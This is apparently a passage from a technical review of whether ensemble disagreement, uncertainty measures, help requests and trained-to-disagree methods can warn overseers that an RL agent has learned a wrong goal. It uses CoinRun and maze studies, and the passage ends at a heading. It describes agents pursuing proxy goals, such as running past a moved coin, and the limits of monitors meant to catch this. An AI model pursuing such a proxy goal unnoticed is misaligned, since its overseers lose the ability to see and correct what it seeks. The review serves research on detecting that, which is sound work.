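Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, left the ensemble with no spread in the earlier comparison of methods, but it takes effect gradually. With a step size of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01, each step multiplies w₁ − w₂ by 0.999, so about 37% of the starting difference remains after 1,000 steps and less than 0.005% after 10,000. Longer training would therefore weaken the alarm even though it adds no information about separated coins.

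D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. Early in an epidemic, the number of infections grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Many pairs of β and D fit the early data equally well but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The starting value of D determined which pair the fitting procedure found. Drawing the starting values from a different distribution also changed the range of forecasts, so that range partly reflects a modelling choice rather than uncertainty about the epidemic.

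### What decided the goal in nearly 300 agents

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) examined causes of differences in learned goals other than the seed. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. The object's color and shape both always marked the goal, so training did not establish whether the agent should seek red things or crosses. Many agents then trained on another object in a second stage, and some also trained with a distractor that earned no reward. The researchers then placed each of the 298 agents in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

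The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Giving each object a single score per agent was enough to predict about 90% of that agent's clear preferences in pairs left out of the calculation. Two things mattered most:

- **How noticeable a feature was to the network.** Shape usually counted for more than colour, and the cross counted most. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses, while an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things. Black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.
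- **What the agent had learned first.** An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became stronger and blocked the new one. Training on a red diamond before a red cross produced much less interest in crosses than training on the red cross alone.

Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. With 57 fitted parameters shared by all the agents, it identified the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last training stage. The full model's error was almost the same on training sequences left out of the fitting.

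Each agent was trained with only one seed, so the study did not measure how much preferences vary between seeds. Brown and Young argue that their many similar training sequences partly make up for this. The predictions are also indirect evidence that the seed did not decide most preferences, because they used no information about the seed and could not have been so accurate if it had. The remaining prediction errors could come from the seeds or from the model's simplifications.

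In these mazes, then, an ensemble trained on a red cross with different seeds might mostly agree on pursuing crosses, even though the training did not specify whether the goal was red objects or crosses. Varying the early training could reveal more alternatives than varying the seed, but the resulting agents would no longer be samples of what the planned training produces, so their disagreement would mean something different. The results also may not hold for other networks, since agents usually went by shape here but by colour in Langosco and colleagues' maze.

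### Making the networks repel each other

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe and colleagues found that a single larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates, including on unfamiliar data, so the ensemble's diversity added little. This is a good reason not to train an ensemble just for better predictions. But a single network, however large, implements one function, so an overseer cannot tell from it that another seed would have led to a different goal.

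D'Angelo and Fortuin's repulsive ensembles (2021) try to produce more useful diversity by training the networks together and pushing them apart. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* gives the update for each member's weights w:

w ← w + η [∇ log p(w | D) − ∇ log ρ(w)]

Here η is the step size and ρ(w) is the density of ensemble members around w, estimated from the distances between members. The first term moves a network towards higher posterior probability, and the second moves it away from crowded regions. The terms cancel everywhere when the density of members matches the posterior. With enough members, the ensemble would spread out like samples from the posterior instead of gathering at its peaks. In the linear example, this would restore the spread in w₁ − w₂ that weight decay removes.

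Repulsion between the weights of ensemble members may not make them behave differently, because deep networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Repulsion in function space avoids this by measuring the distance between the members' outputs, so its effect depends on which inputs the comparison uses. On ordinary CoinRun levels, a coin-seeker and a right-going agent take the same actions, so the distance between them is zero and the repulsion does not favour an ensemble that contains both.

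Function-space repulsion needs some comparison inputs on which the different goals would lead to different behavior, though these inputs don't need labels. Even with such inputs, the method is designed to match the posterior, so a goal with low posterior probability would remain rare in the ensemble.

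## Has uncertainty exposed wrong goals in trained agents?

Uncertainty has not yet exposed wrong goals in trained agents, at least in CoinRun, where researchers have tested the idea most directly. Agents that ask for help when uncertain collect more misplaced coins, but they rarely ask when they come across the coin, and asking at random often works as well or better. Most of these experiments measured the uncertainty of a single network rather than disagreement among several.

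### An agent that can ask for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and tested it on 1,000 levels with the coin in a random place. They paired it with an expert, a second agent that they had trained on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, the first agent either took its own action or asked for help and took the expert's action. Collecting the coin earned 10 points and every other outcome earned 0. The researchers set no penalty for asking, because the value of a supervisor's time varies so much between applications. Instead, they compared methods that asked equally often.

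The agent's network gives each possible action a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities. The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty based on these outputs:

- the highest probability of any action
- the highest logit of any action
- the probability of the action the agent picked
- the logit of the action the agent picked
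- the entropy of all the probabilities

The agent asked for help when one of the first four was too low or the entropy was too high.

To decide what counted as too low, the researchers ran the agent on training levels and recorded each measure at every step. If they set the threshold at the 20th percentile for the probability of the agent's most likely action, for example, the agent would ask whenever that probability was lower than on 80% of training steps.

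When the threshold was set so that the agent would ask on a given percentage of ordinary steps, it asked on very nearly the same percentage of steps in the new levels, where the coin had been moved. For example, a threshold that 20% of ordinary steps would cross was crossed by about 20% of steps in the new levels. The agent therefore seems to have been unsure about as often as before, and an overseer who only counted its requests would have noticed nothing unusual.

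All five measures still improved the agent's score, even when it asked for help very rarely, and none was significantly better than the others. In a notice with the same title as the paper, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024) answers "mostly yes" to whether asking for help can reduce goal misgeneralization, though the methods have substantial weaknesses.

The main weakness was that the agent mostly asked for help once it had reached the right-hand wall, where the coin had always been in training, and rarely when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it became unsure only when the level failed to end as usual. This delay does little harm in CoinRun, because the expert can go back for the coin, but it would matter much more if reaching the wrong goal did damage.

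### Unusual images and random requests

The researchers next looked for anomalies in the agent's observations using Deep-SVDD, a method that trains a network to map ordinary observations into the smallest possible sphere. A new observation counts as more anomalous the further it lands from the centre. One version took the raw image as input, and another took the agent's latent features, the numbers in the second-to-last layer of its network, which summarise the image before the agent chooses an action.

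Both versions did better than the action-based measures, but the raw-image version was only barely better. The raw-image detector had trouble with the coin, possibly because a coin takes up very few pixels compared with the background, ground and monsters.

Trinh and colleagues compared all these methods with an agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking clearly beat the action-based measures and roughly matched Deep-SVDD. The researchers suspect it worked because it spread requests over the whole level, so the expert could guide the agent before it passed the coin. The latent version of Deep-SVDD also asked throughout the level, and they found no correlation between its requests and the coin's appearance.

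The expert knows where to go, so even a request made for no reason can raise the agent's score. A higher score after asking is therefore not evidence that the agent's uncertainty revealed anything about its goal.

### Did the agent represent the coin?

To find out how much better a method could do, the researchers trained two help policies directly on levels with moved coins. At each step, each policy selected either the original agent's action or the expert's. One policy received the raw image, and the other received only the original agent's latent features. Both scored far higher than every other method and even outscored the expert playing alone, but they selected the expert's action in very different situations.

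| Input to the help policy | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when the coin was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Original agent's features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The policy that saw raw images consistently asked for help when the coin appeared in the middle of a level, so the pixels contained enough information to time the request well. However, this policy had learned from rewards on levels with moved coins, and an overseer would not normally have such levels. An overseer who did could retrain the agent on them instead.

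The policy that received the agent's features as input did not appear to respond to the coin. Its queries tended to come near ledges, where the agent had to decide whether and how far to jump. Many coins in its training levels were on ledges, so this was a good strategy even for a policy that could not detect coins. Its high score is another reason not to judge a warning by the reward it brings.

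Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably did not capture the coin's existence. Training had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, which it could do without recognising a coin. Two earlier findings fit this conclusion. Langosco and colleagues' critic gave about the same values with or without a coin, and Shah and colleagues' agent scored almost the same when the coin was invisible.

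The evidence for this explanation is indirect. A help policy might learn to ask for help at ledges even if the features contained a little information about the coin, and earlier layers might represent the coin more clearly. A more direct test would train a simple classifier to predict the coin's position from each layer. But if the explanation is right, no measure based on those features could warn of a misplaced coin, whatever the threshold.

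These uncertainty measures all describe one trained network rather than sampling a posterior over networks with different goals, so their failure doesn't show that sampling several networks would fail too. An exact posterior could still include networks that respond to coins. A deep ensemble is less promising if every training run ignores the coin for the same reason.

### An ensemble and a random timer

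A follow-up by Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026) did include an ensemble, and this time the first request handed control to the expert for the rest of the level. Plaut, a co-author, summarises the results in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*.

The baseline was again random, but this time the agent decided at the start of each level, with a fixed probability, whether to let the expert play. A method beats this baseline only if its requests are better timed or better targeted. Neither the ensemble nor Deep-SVDD beat it. The two best methods were one that used the highest action probability and a heuristic that asked for the expert with a small fixed probability at every step.

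The heuristic works as a crude timer and doesn't use the agent's uncertainty. An agent that has spent longer on a level has had more chances to ask for help. If the probability of asking is 0.5% per step, for example, an agent that finishes in 50 steps has a 22% chance of asking at least once, while one still playing after 500 steps has a 92% chance of having done so. An agent that has passed the coin and is waiting at the wall will therefore probably get help. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

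Using the highest action probability to decide when to ask for help did worse than asking at random in the first study but better in the second. The new rule for handing over control may explain much of the difference. In the first study, the expert took only a single action when the agent asked for help at the wall, whereas in the second, the expert took over for the rest of the level and could fetch the coin. The random baselines also differed, since the first study's baseline closely resembled the second study's heuristic.

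The ensemble result is the most relevant evidence so far, but it is hard to interpret. Plaut does not give the ensemble's size or explain how it measured disagreement. Average returns ranged only from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so an unaided agent apparently still reached the coin in more than 80% of levels, presumably often by accident. Even a perfect warning could therefore have improved the score only a little.

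The ensemble could have failed because all its members ran past the coin, because they disagreed about ordinary jumps as much as about the coin, or because they disagreed at the right moment in levels where the agent would have hit the coin anyway. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than anomaly detectors usually have to find. An ordinary ensemble also isn't designed to contain both goals, unlike methods that give an agent several hypotheses about its reward.

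### Choosing when to ask without seeing the new levels

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 ways of deciding when to ask for help, none of them an ensemble, across 19 environments that included games and simulated robot tasks. Asking at random did surprisingly well here too, and no method came first in more than 3 environments. Simple measures based on logits significantly outperformed Deep-SVDD in 10 environments.

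They also trained help policies on the test conditions. In 15 environments, policies given raw observations did better than those given only the agent's features or action probabilities. They infer that an agent trained only to perform a task on its own does not acquire useful, easily extracted information about its uncertainty. This extends the point about missing representations beyond one game, but the study did not test wrong goals. In its version of CoinRun, the test levels differed in difficulty.

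The study also offers a way to set an alarm's threshold without access to the new levels. The trained agent acts as the expert, and a deliberately undertrained copy acts as the agent that needs help. The chosen threshold is the one that works best for this pair on the training levels. Using real test levels to choose the threshold brought little improvement in most environments, but CoinRun was an exception.

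This method has a more basic problem with goal misgeneralization. The undertrained copy makes mistakes because it lacks skill, but an agent with the wrong goal can be very skilful. A threshold that detects the copy's mistakes might never detect a competent agent running past a coin.

A similar problem arises in theory. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are permanent. The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. Moving a coin changes very few pixels, so a useful measure of similarity would have to give those pixels great weight. To choose that weighting, someone must already suspect that the coin matters.

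### Predicting falls into lava

An older experiment was more favourable to ensembles, though for a different kind of failure. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) began with 5-by-5 grids that each contained one goal square and one lava square. Agents trained on a limited number of grids often walked into lava on new ones. Averaging the action values of nine separately trained networks reduced these accidents. In one example, a network acting alone would have stepped into the lava, but acting on the average of all nine avoided it.

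In a simplified CoinRun where lava was the only obstacle, combining five agents did not significantly reduce falls. The researchers therefore tried to predict the falls instead. Each agent had a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come. They combined the five estimates into one score:

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five values, σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree, and α and β are the weights on μ and σ. The researchers recorded the score on 1,000 new levels and checked how well it separated the moments just before a fall from all others, counting both correct predictions and false alarms.

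For agents trained on only 10 levels, adding the standard deviation improved predictions of a fall on the next step. It helped less for predictions 10 steps ahead or for agents trained on 25 levels. An agent cannot avoid lava once it is in mid-air, so a warning one step ahead may come too late.

These were failures of capability. The agents had lost points for touching lava in training, and the coin was still on the right, so a fall meant they had misjudged a jump. Disagreement between the value functions helped predict such mistakes because the functions were poorly trained on unfamiliar terrain. It may not flag an agent that runs past a coin, because that agent may be crossing familiar terrain without misjudging any jumps.

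Training on more levels teaches agents to jump, so it should reduce their disagreement about jumps, but it need not reduce their disagreement about goals if the coin is always at the end. Kenton and colleagues' results therefore neither support nor rule out using disagreement to warn of a wrong goal.

### What a decisive test would measure

The missing measurement is how much agents trained from different seeds disagree when a misplaced coin comes into view, compared with the rest of the time. To measure this, researchers could train 100 agents that differ only in their seeds, then use levels with moved coins to see which ones go for the coin. It may be that almost none do, so the test would be worth repeating in mazes like those of Ramanauskas and Şimşek, where different seeds are known to produce different preferences.

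Brown and Young's two-object mazes can be used to check the agents' goals. The researchers recorded which object each agent chose and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. The failure rate helps to distinguish agents that are pursuing something else from agents that can't find their way.

All the agents should judge the same frames. One agent could play while the others only report what they would do, since agents playing separately would soon be in different places. Researchers could also record disagreement between value functions, as in the lava experiment. After the playing agent passes a coin, a coin-seeker's value estimate should fall while a right-going agent's stays high. This difference might last longer than the brief difference in their actions.

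Tests need equally careful controls for false alarms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues generated variations of a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese. Some edits moved the cheese, while others added or removed a wall or moved the mouse's starting position. Changes to the walls or starting position alter what the agents see without separating the two goals, so alarms on those levels would mostly be false. A useful warning would go off much more often after the cheese is moved than after these other edits.

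The results should report the false alarm rate per level as well as per frame. If 1% of ordinary frames set off an alarm, a level of 100 frames has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the true figure would probably be lower, but it could still be far above 1%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of ordinary levels set off an alarm, researchers would need to test 299 of them without a false alarm.

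Researchers should also test a single network's entropy, random requests and elapsed time on the same levels, because an ensemble is worth the extra computation only if it beats them. An alarm should count as a success only if it goes off before the agent passes the coin. Plaut suggests changing CoinRun so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal, so an alarm that goes off only once the agent is standing at the wall would not count.

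## Can models be trained to disagree on purpose?

If every ordinary training run produces an agent that goes right instead of seeking the coin, an ensemble of those agents gives no warning. Researchers can instead train networks to fit the same labels while penalising them for agreeing on unlabelled examples. This uncovers rules that ordinary training misses, provided the intended rule and the shortcut give different answers on some of those examples. But a large network can learn to disagree about almost anything, so forced disagreement is weaker evidence than disagreement between posterior samples.

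### Several heads on one network

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method called DivDis. In the paper's running example, every cow is photographed on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could use either the animal or the background to label every photograph correctly. DivDis uses one network with a shared body and several small output layers, called heads, that each make their own prediction.

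1. Every head learns to predict the training labels.
2. The heads also receive unlabelled images from the setting where the model will be used, which might include cows in a desert. A penalty pushes their predictions on these images towards statistical independence.
3. A person labels a few of the images on which the heads differ most, and the head that gets the most right becomes the final model.

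The first two steps happen together, by minimising

Σᵢ fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

Here fit(fᵢ) is the usual classification loss of head i on the training data, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the other terms. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions across the unlabelled images, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. The last term keeps each head's overall mix of predictions close to an expected mix p(y), so that a head can't avoid the mutual information penalty by classifying every unlabelled image as a camel.

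Rewarding plain disagreement would be simpler, but it can produce a head that has learned nothing new. Suppose half the unlabelled images show cows, half the images of each animal show grass, and the first head classifies images by their background.

| Second head | Images on which the heads agree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Goes by the background | 100% | 1 bit |
| Goes by the background and gives the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit |
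| Goes by the animal | 50% | 0 |

Only the third head uses a different feature, and only it escapes the penalty.

The main test used photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds. Lee and colleagues removed every training image of a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, so the background predicted the label perfectly. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4% with two heads, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. Using labels to pick the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised accuracy only to 36.0%, because neither member had learned to classify by the bird. In the same setting, DivDis with four labels did better than two methods that retrained on 128 labels.

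In a toy problem with three useful features, Lee and colleagues found that independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mix of the three, while the DivDis heads relied on different ones.

### One network against another

D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed, trains an ordinary network first. It then trains a second network to fit the same labels but contradict the first on unlabelled data. With two classes, the penalty for each unlabelled input is

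−log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to class 0, and so on. The quantity in brackets is the chance that the two networks would answer differently if each drew an answer from its own probabilities.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that training for disagreement works in a simple case where colour and shape each determine the training labels. If the first network uses only colour, the second learns to use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled data containing the combinations of colour and shape that are missing from training.

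D-BAT was tested on handwritten digits whose colour revealed the answer in training but was random in the test. An ordinary network scored 12.3% and the better D-BAT network 90.2%. In another version, the training and test images contained only the digits 0 to 4, and the unlabelled images contained only 5 to 9 in random colours. D-BAT still scored 90.1%, compared with 27.1% for an ordinary network. The unlabelled examples an overseer uses may therefore not need to resemble deployment closely, as long as they separate features that occur together in training. The result was weaker on a harder task that paired digits with vehicles, where replacing the vehicles in the unlabelled images with other objects cut D-BAT's accuracy from 73.3% to 58.0%.

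Pagliardini and colleagues also tested whether the networks were less confident about unfamiliar objects. They trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as unlabelled data, and tested on CIFAR-100. Ordinary ensembles often gave one class a probability above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's top probabilities were below 0.7. However, the test used new kinds of object, not familiar objects in a combination for which two rules give different answers.

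Accuracy depends heavily on how often the shortcut and the intended rule disagree on the unlabelled images. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang et al., 2023) varied the share of these images on which the two rules agree. D-BAT did best when this share was zero, and DivDis did best when it was one half. Away from these values, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points, and both methods did no better than chance as the share approached 100%.

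This would be a problem in CoinRun, where the two goals lead to different actions only near the coin. If the actions match on 90% of frames and each answer is equally common overall, the intended rule shares 0.53 bits of mutual information with the shortcut, so the DivDis penalty would favour some other second head. An overseer would have to concentrate on the frames near the coin, which requires already suspecting that the coin matters.

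### Ruling out differences in single pixels

Teney and colleagues compare what the models respond to instead of what they predict. A model's input gradient shows which small changes to the pixels would alter its prediction most. They penalize the squared cosine of the angle between two models' gradients on each training image, so the penalty is zero when the models respond to unrelated changes.

Models can easily satisfy this penalty in useless ways, because an image has far more pixels than meaningful ways to vary. Used alone, the penalty produced models that each relied on one or a few pixels. The researchers added a second penalty that keeps each gradient close to the directions in which natural images vary. They estimated these directions from unlabelled images, which lie on what they call the data manifold.

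They tested both penalties on collages of four small pictures: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one picture was enough to predict the label, but in each of four tests, only one picture still predicted it. With ordinary training, the model learned to use only the digit, scoring 99.8% on the digit test and about 50% on the other three. The table gives the accuracy of the best model for each test, averaged over the four tests.

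| Training | Models trained | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 62.5% |
| Different gradients only | 1,024 | 71.9% |
| Different gradients, close to the data manifold | 8 | 76.2% |
| The same, then further training on each model's own features | 8 | 84.8% |
| Trained on the test conditions | – | 85.5% |

These figures assume that someone always picks the right model. Teney and colleagues say that choosing a model without labels from the new setting remains a problem. On tumour images from hospitals absent from training, their method raised accuracy from 68.4% to 82.5%, again with perfect selection. DivDis reached 90.4% on the same benchmark.

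Teney and colleagues also suggest a measure that doesn't require selecting among the models, though they leave testing it to future work. An overseer could keep adding models under both penalties and count how many still fit the training data. If only one does, the data leave little room for another rule, and if ten do, the task is badly underspecified.

### Two readings of the reward in CoinRun

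DivDis and D-BAT were built for classifiers. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to an agent by looking for different explanations of its reward. Its algorithm, ACE, belongs to the company Aligned AI.

The agent first trained on ordinary levels, where it saw which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures, each of which scored highly under a different candidate. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

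| Agent | Got the coin in 50,000 test levels |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

ACE with human feedback did 16.2 points better than an agent that blindly moved right, while the standard agent did only 3.6 points better. Armstrong and colleagues also show the ACE agent turning back for a coin it had jumped past, in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall.

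The version without feedback shows that an agent can act sensibly before anyone determines which reward is intended, because it can often satisfy both in one level. Averaging would help less if the two goals conflicted.

The experiment comes close to the warning that overseers want, because the system showed that training had left two readings of the reward open, and a single choice decided between them. But ACE is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check why it arrived at these two readings and not, say, one about the colour of the ground. It also had extra practice on levels where Armstrong and colleagues had moved the coins themselves. They did not compare it with an agent that practised on the same levels for the "go right" reward, so some of the improvement may come from the practice.

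### Where do distinguishing situations come from?

Before deployment, designers can collect or create unlabelled examples that separate the rules. The hospital study used images from a new hospital, and the digit experiment used related images with different content. Designers can also edit existing levels or recombine their parts. Random sampling works poorly when such examples are rare. If one example in 1,000 separates the rules, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

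Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary to find levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. If returns run from 0 to 1 and 1% of the levels distinguish the goals, pursuing the proxy lowers the average return by at most 0.01, and imperfect training may never correct so small a loss. The adversary instead searches for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. Regret is the best achievable return on a level minus the return the agent gets. A mouse that ignores the cheese and heads for the corner will then meet more and more mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

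They prove a result for each kind of training, where ε is how far training falls short of its objective. Training on the average permits a policy that pursues the proxy whenever distinguishing levels make up no more than ε of the mix. Training against a perfect adversary gives a policy within ε of optimal on any mix of the available levels.

In the maze where the cheese is usually in the corner, agents trained with any of the adversarial methods learned to seek the cheese when distinguishing levels made up about 1% of the mix, compared with about 10% for ordinary training. Some of the methods needed even fewer. The simpler adversary stores high-regret levels and replays them, while a more advanced one also edits them to make similar levels. When the researchers gave the editing adversary the exact best return for each level, it kept agents from learning the proxy goal in all three games at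 every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

The method needs a correct reward in distinguishing levels and an adversary that can reach those levels. If the original mix contains no distinguishing levels, replaying levels cannot help, but the editing adversary could still succeed if its edits can create them.

Measuring regret is also difficult. When the exact best return wasn't available, the methods used the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. In a game about collecting keys and opening chests, agents rarely reached a high return by chance on distinguishing levels. The estimates therefore misled the adversary, and the editing method did worse than ordinary training.

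An overseer without a reliable reward could have the adversary search for disagreement instead of regret, looking for levels where two agents trained to differ end up in different places. Regret is zero on a level that nobody can solve, but disagreement can be high there, so the overseer would also need to check that each agent is acting competently.

### An alternative exists, but how likely is it?

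When models sampled from the posterior disagree, the size of the disagreement reflects how probable each alternative is. Training models to disagree loses this information. If a method finds one coin-seeker and pairs it with one right-going agent, their disagreement at the coin can reach one bit, whether coin-seekers make up half of the posterior or a millionth of it.

In the linear example, the weights (100, −99) fit every training point as well as the coin-seeker's (1, 0), but they value a lone coin at 100, which is about 140 standard deviations from the exact posterior's mean. A method that only maximised disagreement would select that value over the coin-seeker's 1. Repulsive ensembles, which aim to match the posterior, avoid this, but goals with low posterior probability will also be rare in the ensemble.

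Benoit and colleagues make the same objection by counting the possible labellings. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training data and still give any labels to other images, so 20 unlabelled images with two classes allow more than a million alternatives. They also prove that a varied set of labellings need not include an accurate one. For 1,000 unlabelled images, there can be 1,999 sets of labels such that any two agree on at most half the images, yet none is right about more than half.

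DivDis and D-BAT work because networks find some rules easier to learn than others, and the penalty usually leads to another fairly easy rule. Success therefore depends on whether the intended rule is easy for the network being trained. In Benoit and colleagues' tests, replacing the best choice of network and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. Adding more hypotheses did not make up for this. On the bird photographs, D-BAT with its second-best network scored 57.1% with either two or five hypotheses.

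The best network can also change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with two constructed sets of unlabelled images. With one set, a fully connected network scored 89.2% and a ResNet-18 scored 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network scored 55.4% and the ResNet-18 scored 77.0%. An overseer who forces two agents to differ and finds no coin-seeker may have used the wrong network or the wrong levels.

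Networks can also satisfy the penalty without learning anything about the task. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails when a network can tell the unlabelled data from the training data more easily than it can learn a new feature. If the levels with moved coins also had a new background, for example, the second agent could go right on familiar backgrounds and do something else on new ones, so the two agents would disagree constantly for reasons unrelated to the coins.

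### Measuring forced disagreement against a baseline

One reply is to measure how much more easily networks learn to disagree about new inputs than about familiar ones. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) describes a detector based on this comparison. The detector takes a trained classifier and a small batch of new, unlabelled examples, then trains further classifiers to match the training labels while contradicting the original classifier on the new batch. Each new example in a batch of n has weight 1/(n + 1), so contradicting the whole batch counts for less than getting one training example right.

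The detector repeats this procedure on 100 batches of unseen examples from the training distribution. It raises an alarm only if disagreement on the new batch exceeds disagreement on 95% of these batches, which keeps the false-alarm rate at about 5%. A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' average predictions. The table shows how often each method detected a real change from ten examples.

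| Change in the data | Ordinary ensemble, disagreement | Ordinary ensemble, entropy | Trained to disagree, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected CIFAR-10 photographs | 23% | 33% | 35% |
| Tumour images from new hospitals | 10% | 14% | 97% |
| Heart-disease records from other health systems | 2% | 13% | 45% |

Forced disagreement helped a lot with the hospital images but hardly at all with the re-collected photographs, where the change was subtle. With 50 photographs, forced disagreement detected the change 92% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary ensemble's entropy. A moved coin is also a subtle change, so an overseer might need many levels to detect it.

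Ginsberg and colleagues found that if training continues too long, the classifiers learn to contradict the original on nearly every example, familiar or new, so their disagreement no longer distinguishes the two. The detector can show only that a batch goes beyond what training determined, so new scenery in CoinRun could trigger it as easily as a moved coin.

Another reply is to use a few labelled examples to set the probabilities. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) give every head of a network the same initial weight, then multiply each weight by exp(−L), where L is that head's total loss on the labelled examples. If each mistake adds 1 to the loss, a head that gets five examples right ends up with 148 times the weight of a head that gets all five wrong. If those are the only two heads, the first head's share of the weight rises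 from 50% to 99.3%.

These weights measure how well each head fits the labelled examples, so an overseer can't get probabilities from them until someone supplies labels. Before that, a goal's weight is just its share of the heads, which depends on how the designer built the network. The method also cannot recover a rule that no combination of heads can express.

Ordinary training runs could supply the missing probabilities. An overseer could use the two agents trained to disagree only for finding levels where competent agents behave differently, then run the deployment candidate and 50 ordinary agents on those levels. If three of the 50 fetch the coin, about 6% of training runs probably lead to coin-seeking. If none do, the rate is probably below 6%, and the agent forced to seek the coin has exposed an error that all 50 share and that their agreement would have hidden. The overseer would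 spend some time on irrelevant differences, but anyone watching the videos could dismiss them.

None of these studies tried this combination. It also relies on a person who can recognise the intended behaviour, and an engineer checking code for very subtle bugs could not do that.

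## Does disagreement survive in large models that share pretraining?

Training 50 agents from scratch is practical for a platform game, but not for a large language model. Developers pretrain one model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples or rewards. A practical ensemble will therefore usually consist of several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model. In the experiments so far, most of the disagreement seen between separately pretrained models was missing between such copies, and even the separately pretrained models shared some serious errors.

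### Why disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Size alone may reduce disagreement, even without shared pretraining. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse and starts with a case where it must happen. Suppose someone trains many networks, splits them into groups of M, and treats each group's average prediction as a single model. As M grows, every group's average approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce, so disagreement between the groups approaches zero.

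The networks themselves still disagree as much as ever, because the total splits exactly into two parts:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

If half of all CoinRun agents fetch a moved coin and half run past it, single agents disagree by one bit. If the agents were averaged in groups of 100, each group would predict a chance close to 50% of fetching the coin, so the groups would disagree by only about 0.007 bits. Comparing these averages would miss nearly all the disagreement, which is between agents in the same group.

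Kirsch tested this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, comparing them first individually and then in groups of two to twelve. As the groups grew, disagreement on photographs of house numbers collapsed, and it slowly became less useful for telling those photographs from familiar images.

The hypothesis is that a wide network itself acts like an ensemble, because its layers average over many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less. In a test on handwritten digits, ensembles of ten small networks did disagree less as the networks became wider, although accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing, which the networks had not been trained on.

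However, disagreement became slightly better at telling clothing from digits, probably because it decreased most on the digits. An overseer who set the alarm relative to familiar inputs would have lost nothing here. This may not be typical, since Fellaji and Pennerath had found that detection got significantly worse for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch also looked for hidden disagreement inside a single wide network. The method learned ten masks, each of which kept only some rows and columns of the weights, leaving a smaller network. The ten smaller networks disagreed almost as much as ten full networks trained separately. Kirsch says this result is consistent with the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. The method also rewarded the masks for being different, so some of the disagreement may come from that reward.

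### Visible and invisible error

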